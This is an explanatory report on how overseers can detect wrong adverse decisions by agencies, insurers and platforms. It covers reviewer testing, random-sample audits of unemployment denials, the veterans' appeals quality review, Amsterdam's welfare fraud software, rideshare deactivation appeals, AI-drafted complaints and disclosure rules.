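Some disclosures would help outsiders spot a weak review. Ranking Digital Rights uses *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, one of its standards for technology companies, to assess whether a company discloses that someone not involved in the original action reviews each appeal. The standard also covers the role of automation, whether users can submit additional information, and whether they receive reasons. But a company could meet all of these criteria and still uphold most of its mistakes.

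To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, the agency would have to give them cases with known answers. It could mix unmarked test files into their normal work and use trained callers to test the phone reviews. In the example, the records check would correct about 80% of the wrong refusals and the phone call about 20%. The test also has to include correct refusals, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every refusal would get a perfect score.

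The agency could then hide the software's score from a random half of the reviewers. If that half corrected many more of the test errors than the other half, seeing the score was probably making reviewers too ready to agree with the software. If that half corrected fewer, the score was giving reviewers useful information, and hiding it from everyone would be a mistake.

Recording why each reviewer reversed a decision would also help. A reversal could follow from a new document, an extra check, a different reading of the same facts, or goodwill. Managers could use these records to see which checks belong in the original process, and to test whether the same fault still appears in new decisions after an attempted fix.

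Satisfaction surveys can still be useful if the agency compares them with the results of a second, more thorough review of refusals that the first reviewers upheld. If people who were wrongly refused rate the first review as highly as people who were correctly refused, the ratings don't measure its accuracy.

The test files are also limited because they contain only mistakes somebody thought to include. An agency that trusts its household register would not think to include a case where the register is two years out of date.

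## How can overseers find errors that nobody contests?

Overseers can audit decisions themselves or try to get more people to contest them. Audits give a better estimate of how many errors a system makes because they don't depend on who complains. But people sometimes know about a fault that no auditor would think to look for, such as an out-of-date household register, so complaints are useful even to an overseer who audits well.

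### Checking a random sample

In an earlier example, a benefit agency made 10,000 adverse decisions, and 200 people appealed and 120 won. To find out how many of the other 9,800 decisions were wrong, an overseer can pick 400 of them at random and have someone re-examine each one. If 40 turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.029,

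or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. That means roughly 700 to 1,300 wrong decisions that nobody appealed. If the true figure is near the middle of that range, appeals corrected only about one error in nine.

People's reasons for staying silent can't distort this estimate, because the overseer picks the files at random. The same method would easily distinguish System A from System B, whose appeal records were almost identical. A random sample of 400 denials from each system would contain about 20 errors for System A and 80 for System B.

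The margin depends on the number of files in the sample and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. An agency that makes a million decisions can get the same precision from 400 files as a smaller agency can. Halving the margin takes four times as many files. The margin is also wider for small groups within the sample. If only 40 of the 400 files belong to people who don't speak the main language, the margin for that group is about 9 points.

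The margin of error also covers only chance variation in which cases are sampled. If reviewers miss a third of the errors in the cases they check, the true error rate is about 15%, and a larger sample won't correct the underestimate.

### Denied unemployment claims

The United States audits its unemployment insurance in this way. O'Rourke (2025) explains in *Workers Denied* that the federal Denied Claims Accuracy programme randomly samples at least 150 denials of each of three types from every state each year. Monetary denials go to people who earned too little to qualify, and separation denials go to people whose jobs ended for a disqualifying reason, such as quitting. Nonseparation denials cover most other reasons, such as not looking for work. Investigators read the case file, conduct new interviews and collect new data.

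These are the national results for 2023:

| Type of denial | Denials checked | Improper | Share of improper denials the agency had already resolved | Share that normal procedure couldn't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 7,469 | 11.3% | 13.1% | 44.7% |
| Separation | 7,719 | 11.1% | 2.2% | 20.7% |
| Nonseparation | 7,726 | 12.9% | 10.5% | 37.6% |

The monetary and nonseparation samples represent about 4.7 million denials, so these rates imply roughly 590,000 improper denials of those two types in a year. The figures don't separate decisions by software from decisions by staff.

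The new interviews matter because an auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the procedure would have passed almost half of the improper monetary denials (last column).

The U.S. Department of Labor also calculates an adjusted rate, which leaves out improper denials that the agency had already corrected or the worker had already overturned on appeal. The gap between the two rates shows how many errors the ordinary process catches. If 12% of denials are improper and the adjusted rate is 11%, the process has caught one error in twelve. The programme aims to complete most cases within 90 days, so a successful appeal that takes longer won't count.

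The audits can also point to a cause. In Georgia, 34.8% of monetary denials were improper, though that estimate comes from only 146 cases and has a margin of error of about 8 points. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors. A worker whose employer reported too little pay is in much the same position as the woman whose household register was out of date.

Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. In California, 97% of monetary denials contained an error, but only about 26% were improper. In most of the others, the agency had mishandled a required check of the worker's more recent earnings, but the worker wouldn't have qualified anyway.

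Finding an error doesn't always help the person it harmed. O'Rourke reports that Georgia couldn't pay more than a quarter of the people it had improperly denied, probably because its rules made the decisions final. Workers can also lose money if they stop filing weekly claims after a denial, because a state that reverses the denial pays only for the weeks they claimed.

Audits can lapse when overseers most need them. The improper rate for monetary denials reached 17.7% in 2020, and the programme reported no figures for the following year because of the pandemic.

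### An audit that didn't reduce errors

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over American veterans' benefits, also checked decisions at random, with much worse results. Human judges made those decisions, but an agency that audits software could repeat the Board's mistake.

The board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to test whether the reviews worked. Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have differed only in whether they were reviewed. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed, or on how often their cases came back to the board for another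 decision (a remand).

The researchers concluded that the review was probably ineffective by design. The board used it to produce an accuracy score, so finding more errors would have lowered the score. According to *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019), the board reported accuracy of 91–95% for over a decade while counting errors very leniently. When the lawyers passed a decision as error-free and the veteran appealed, the case came back to the board nearly three-quarters of the time.

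That doesn't mean three-quarters of the decisions they passed were wrong. Veterans with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, and a court can send back a decision just because the judge explained it badly. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases doesn't have these problems, so it is better evidence that the review failed.

An overseer can reduce the risk of inflated audit scores by giving the audit to people who don't benefit from a high score. It also takes little work to compare the auditors' verdicts with later appeal rulings. If courts keep sending back decisions that the auditors passed, someone should review how the auditors are judging cases.

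Counts of closed cases can mislead in a similar way. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that in one quarter of 2016, 7% of the cases the benefits administration counted as resolved had ended because the veteran died waiting.

### Testing software before it affects anyone

An overseer can look for errors before there is anyone to complain. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, software that scored welfare applications and sent the riskiest to investigators. The software didn't refuse anyone, but investigators could ask for bank statements and visit applicants' homes.

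Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested its software, using results that the city provided. The city first ran the software on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The software was biased against applicants without Dutch citizenship, who were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged.

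The city then retrained the software, giving more weight to some past cases and less to others. This removed most of the gap on the test data, so from June to August 2023 the city used the software on all new applications. The earlier bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The software was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but they mostly increased, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

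Through the tests, the city learned about these mistakes without relying on applicants to report them. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

But the first test was a poor guide to how the system performed in use. One likely problem was that more than half of the past cases in the training data needed investigation, while staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also made the live results harder to interpret by replacing the old process completely. If it had kept sending a random share of applications to staff, it could have compared the two processes.

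The result of a bias test also depends on which error rate it measures. In the first version, the software wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which suggests bias against the non-Dutch. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch, which suggests the reverse. The city reasonably chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly, but it could not have settled that choice by testing.

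### Reopening similar decisions

A successful appeal can lead overseers to other errors if they know why the decision was wrong. Suppose a reviewer restores the woman's home care after learning that her son had moved out. The agency could then search for everyone whose hours it cut because the register listed an adult relative, and phone them. If 200 of 500 such cases were wrong, the agency would find four errors for every ten calls. A random check of decisions with a 10% error rate would find one for every ten.

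The search finds only one kind of error, so it can't show how many errors the system makes overall, as a random sample can. It also depends on someone recording the reason for the reversal and being able and willing to reopen other files. Michigan eventually did this with its fraud findings, but the department behind Robodebt long failed to.

Courts can sometimes force an organisation to reconsider many cases at once through a class action. American veterans have largely lost this option in appeals. Wagner (2025) argues that the requirements for class members in a federal court's 2022 ruling, *Skaar v. McDonough*, effectively eliminated class actions at that stage. Wagner proposes that the board create its own procedure for deciding cases together, and that the veterans' court adopt rules for joining cases.

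Joining cases saves work and makes a shared fault easier to notice. But if it covers only people who have already appealed, it doesn't help those who haven't, and an agency has to search its own files to find them.

### Reviewing decisions without waiting for an appeal

An organisation can also send decisions to a reviewer automatically. Medicare Advantage insurers do this when they uphold a denial on appeal, so the patient doesn't have to appeal twice. But a patient who never files the first appeal doesn't benefit.

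Reviewing every denial would help those patients but would be expensive. In 2024, it would have meant 4.1 million reviews, almost nine times the number of appeals (about 470,000). An insurer could instead send reviewers the denials that would do the most harm if wrong, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate the error rate.

The reviewer would still have to contact the patient or doctor, because the original file may lack the document or fact that would make an appeal succeed.

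### Representatives for people who lose their accounts

Washington State has made it easier for rideshare drivers to contest a deactivation, in which a company blocks them from its app. Companies must tell drivers how to reach Drivers Union, which represents drivers in appeals under a contract with the state. L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* explains that drivers can appeal eligible blocks of three or more consecutive days.

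*FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of drivers who qualified for union representation between July 2021 and December 2023 had their deactivations overturned. The union says it has helped more than 1,400 drivers get their accounts back and recover more than $3.5 million. The 80% covers only drivers who contacted the union and qualified for its help, so it isn't an error rate for all deactivations.

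Figures from New York suggest that the success rate of appeals can depend heavily on which cases are counted. The Independent Drivers Guild says it won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in one year, or 90% of the cases it opened. But Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* describes a survey in which 95% of 154 Uber drivers who had tried to appeal, through Uber or the guild, were still locked out. The guild disputes the survey and suggests that its responses may be fraudulent. Both figures could still be roughly right if the guild opens only the more promising cases.

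Drivers in Washington can claim lost earnings as well as get their accounts back, which makes an appeal more worthwhile. The claim is based on average daily earnings in the 12 weeks before the deactivation. A driver who earned $8,400 in those 84 days made $100 a day, so the claim for a 60-day lockout would be $6,000 plus 12% interest. Union staff used to calculate this from screenshots of the driver's phone, which was slow and led to mistakes.

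Rao and colleagues built FareShare, which imports a driver's trip records and produces a report that lawyers can use in arbitration. In a three-month trial, 122 users connected 178 accounts. Gathering the earnings data took 2–3 minutes instead of 20–25, and preparing the report took about 2 minutes instead of 2–3 hours. In one dispute, the lawyers also used location records to confirm a trip that the company had left out, which was a use the researchers hadn't planned.

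About 20% of the accounts failed to import. Uber's security system also sent some drivers warnings about a login from the wrong city, which made them afraid of losing access again. Staff kept collecting screenshots as a backup.

FareShare probably helps the union handle more cases, but a driver still has to contact the union first. FareShare doesn't write the appeal or judge whether the deactivation was wrong, and the trial didn't measure whether more drivers won their appeals.

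Drivers elsewhere may have no way to appeal a deactivation. Wallace's *USA: Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an organisation representing about 20,000 app-based workers sued Uber in California, alleging that the company had ignored a legal duty to provide appeals.

### Appeals written with AI

Chatbots can explain where to complain and write a first draft of the complaint, which could help people who don't know their rights or can't face the paperwork. News outlets now recommend using them this way, for example in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026). There is much less evidence on whether appeals written with AI succeed more often.

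Complaint bodies have reported large increases in complaints, some of which they attribute to AI. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 in 2025, up 54% from 2,264. The office believes this is partly because AI tools suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help. The number of inquiries it opened rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492, so inquiries fell from about 18 per 100 complaints to 14. The additional complaints may have been weaker or outside the office's powers, or the staff may have been too busy to open more inquiries.

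Other bodies report problems with the quality of complaints. Australia's financial complaints authority received over 30,000 complaints between January and March 2026, 23% more than in the same months of 2025. It told Capital Brief that complaints written with AI sometimes include irrelevant or inaccurate information (*AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*). Wagiet (2026), in *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa*, reports a similar problem with claims that look factual but are wrong or invented.

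AI can also cause disputes that might not otherwise have happened. Belgium's pensions ombudsman says that some people ask an AI tool about their pension, then doubt the pension service when its answer differs from the tool's (European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*).

It's hard to tell how much of the growth in complaints is due to AI. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau more than doubled in 2025, from about 3.2 million to 6.6 million, and 88% concerned credit or consumer reporting (Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026)). Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, cites an American study that found signs of AI-written text in 18% of the bureau's complaints. If that share still held in 2025, AI would have helped write about 1.2 million complaints, equal to roughly a third of the increase. Some of the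 people who filed them would have complained anyway, but the share may well have risen since the study. Rosenbaum calls the evidence for AI's role circumstantial but would be surprised if AI had played no part.

### Would cheap appeals overwhelm reviewers?

An overseer can learn from many appeals by checking a sample of them, even though Prendergast's model suggests that complaints become useless as a signal when complaining is so easy that everyone who is refused does it.

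Suppose an AI tool makes it easy to appeal System B's 100,000 denials, 20,000 of which are wrong. Appeals rise from 10% to 60% of wrongly denied people and from 1% to 40% of rightly denied people. The table shows the results if reviewers always decide correctly.

| | Appeals are hard | Appeals are easy, and reviewers handle them all | Appeals are easy, but reviewers can handle only 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
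| Appeals from wrongly denied people | 2,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Appeals from rightly denied people | 800 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Errors corrected | 2,000 | 12,000 | About 2,700 |
| Appeals still waiting | 0 | 0 | 34,000 |

If the agency hires enough reviewers, appeals correct six times as many errors, even though the overturn rate falls from 71% to 27%. An agency that judged appeals by their success rate might wrongly conclude that the tool had only encouraged baseless complaints.

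If the agency doesn't hire anyone, the people who appeal are worse off. Someone with a good case used to win, but now has less than a one-in-four chance of getting a review. The overseer is still better informed. A random sample of 400 of the 44,000 appeals would contain about 109 with merit, which implies roughly 10,000 to 14,000 wrong denials among all the appeals. Before the tool, the overseer could prove only 2,000 from the record.

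This assumes that AI-written appeals take no longer to review than others. If reviewers have to check invented facts and irrelevant laws, they will review fewer cases. The agency could reduce the problem by asking people to state which fact they dispute and provide their evidence, instead of writing a long letter.

Veterans' benefits are a rough real-life example of a large increase in challenges. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* reports that supplemental claims, which let veterans seek another decision, grew from 50,102 in the 2019 financial year to 685,669 in 2025. Despite this growth, about half still led to at least partial relief. But the growth had other causes, including a 2022 law that covered more illnesses from toxic exposure, and a successful supplemental claim doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong.

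### What organisations have to publish

Disclosure rules can at least show how many people don't contest decisions. The US rule that took effect for insurers in 2026 doesn't do this, because it requires insurers to disclose percentages but not the number of denials or appeals. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (2026) notes that insurers also don't have to disclose the reasons for denials, so outsiders can't assess whether a denial was appropriate.

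The percentages can be confusing. In April, KFF noted that UnitedHealthcare's website reported approving 95% of prior authorisation requests in Medicare Advantage. In August, KFF combined the company's contract-level reports, weighted by enrolment, and found that the insurer had denied 17% of standard requests. The different methods may explain the gap, but a patient choosing a plan could not easily tell.

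The government has started to improve the rule. Under its July 2026 template, insurers are expected to publish the counts behind each percentage, though they still don't have to. A proposed rule would require these counts and the number of requests that remain denied after appeal. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Those figures could help researchers compare automated and human denials if insurers also reported appeals separately for each.

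Published data can lead to changes even when nobody appeals. Massachusetts required some insurers to submit detailed figures in 2025, including the type of service. It later banned prior authorisation for a range of services, including some that insurers nearly always approved.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report accuracy figures, and platforms must explain how they calculated them. Agarwal and colleagues note that the reporting template calls for precision (the share of removals that were right) and recall (the share of violations that the software caught). But a platform can still rely on complaints or just a description instead of sampling its decisions, and only a sample would reveal mistakes that users didn't contest.

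| Rule | Number of appeals | Share of appeals that succeed | Error rate for unappealed decisions | Error target fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US prior authorisation rule | Optional | Required for standard requests | Not required | Not required |
| Proposed US rule | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Digital Services Act | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |

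If an organisation set a target in advance, overseers could use reversals to test its promise. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a platform might choose a target it could easily meet. They suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally and explain any change.

The error rate for unappealed decisions would be more useful. A regulator could require organizations to estimate it from a random sample and to report the sample size and how they checked the files. If each file takes two hours, checking 400 would take one person about five months. A large insurer could easily afford that, but a small housing office might not. Several offices could share auditors, who would also have less reason to understate any one office's error rate.
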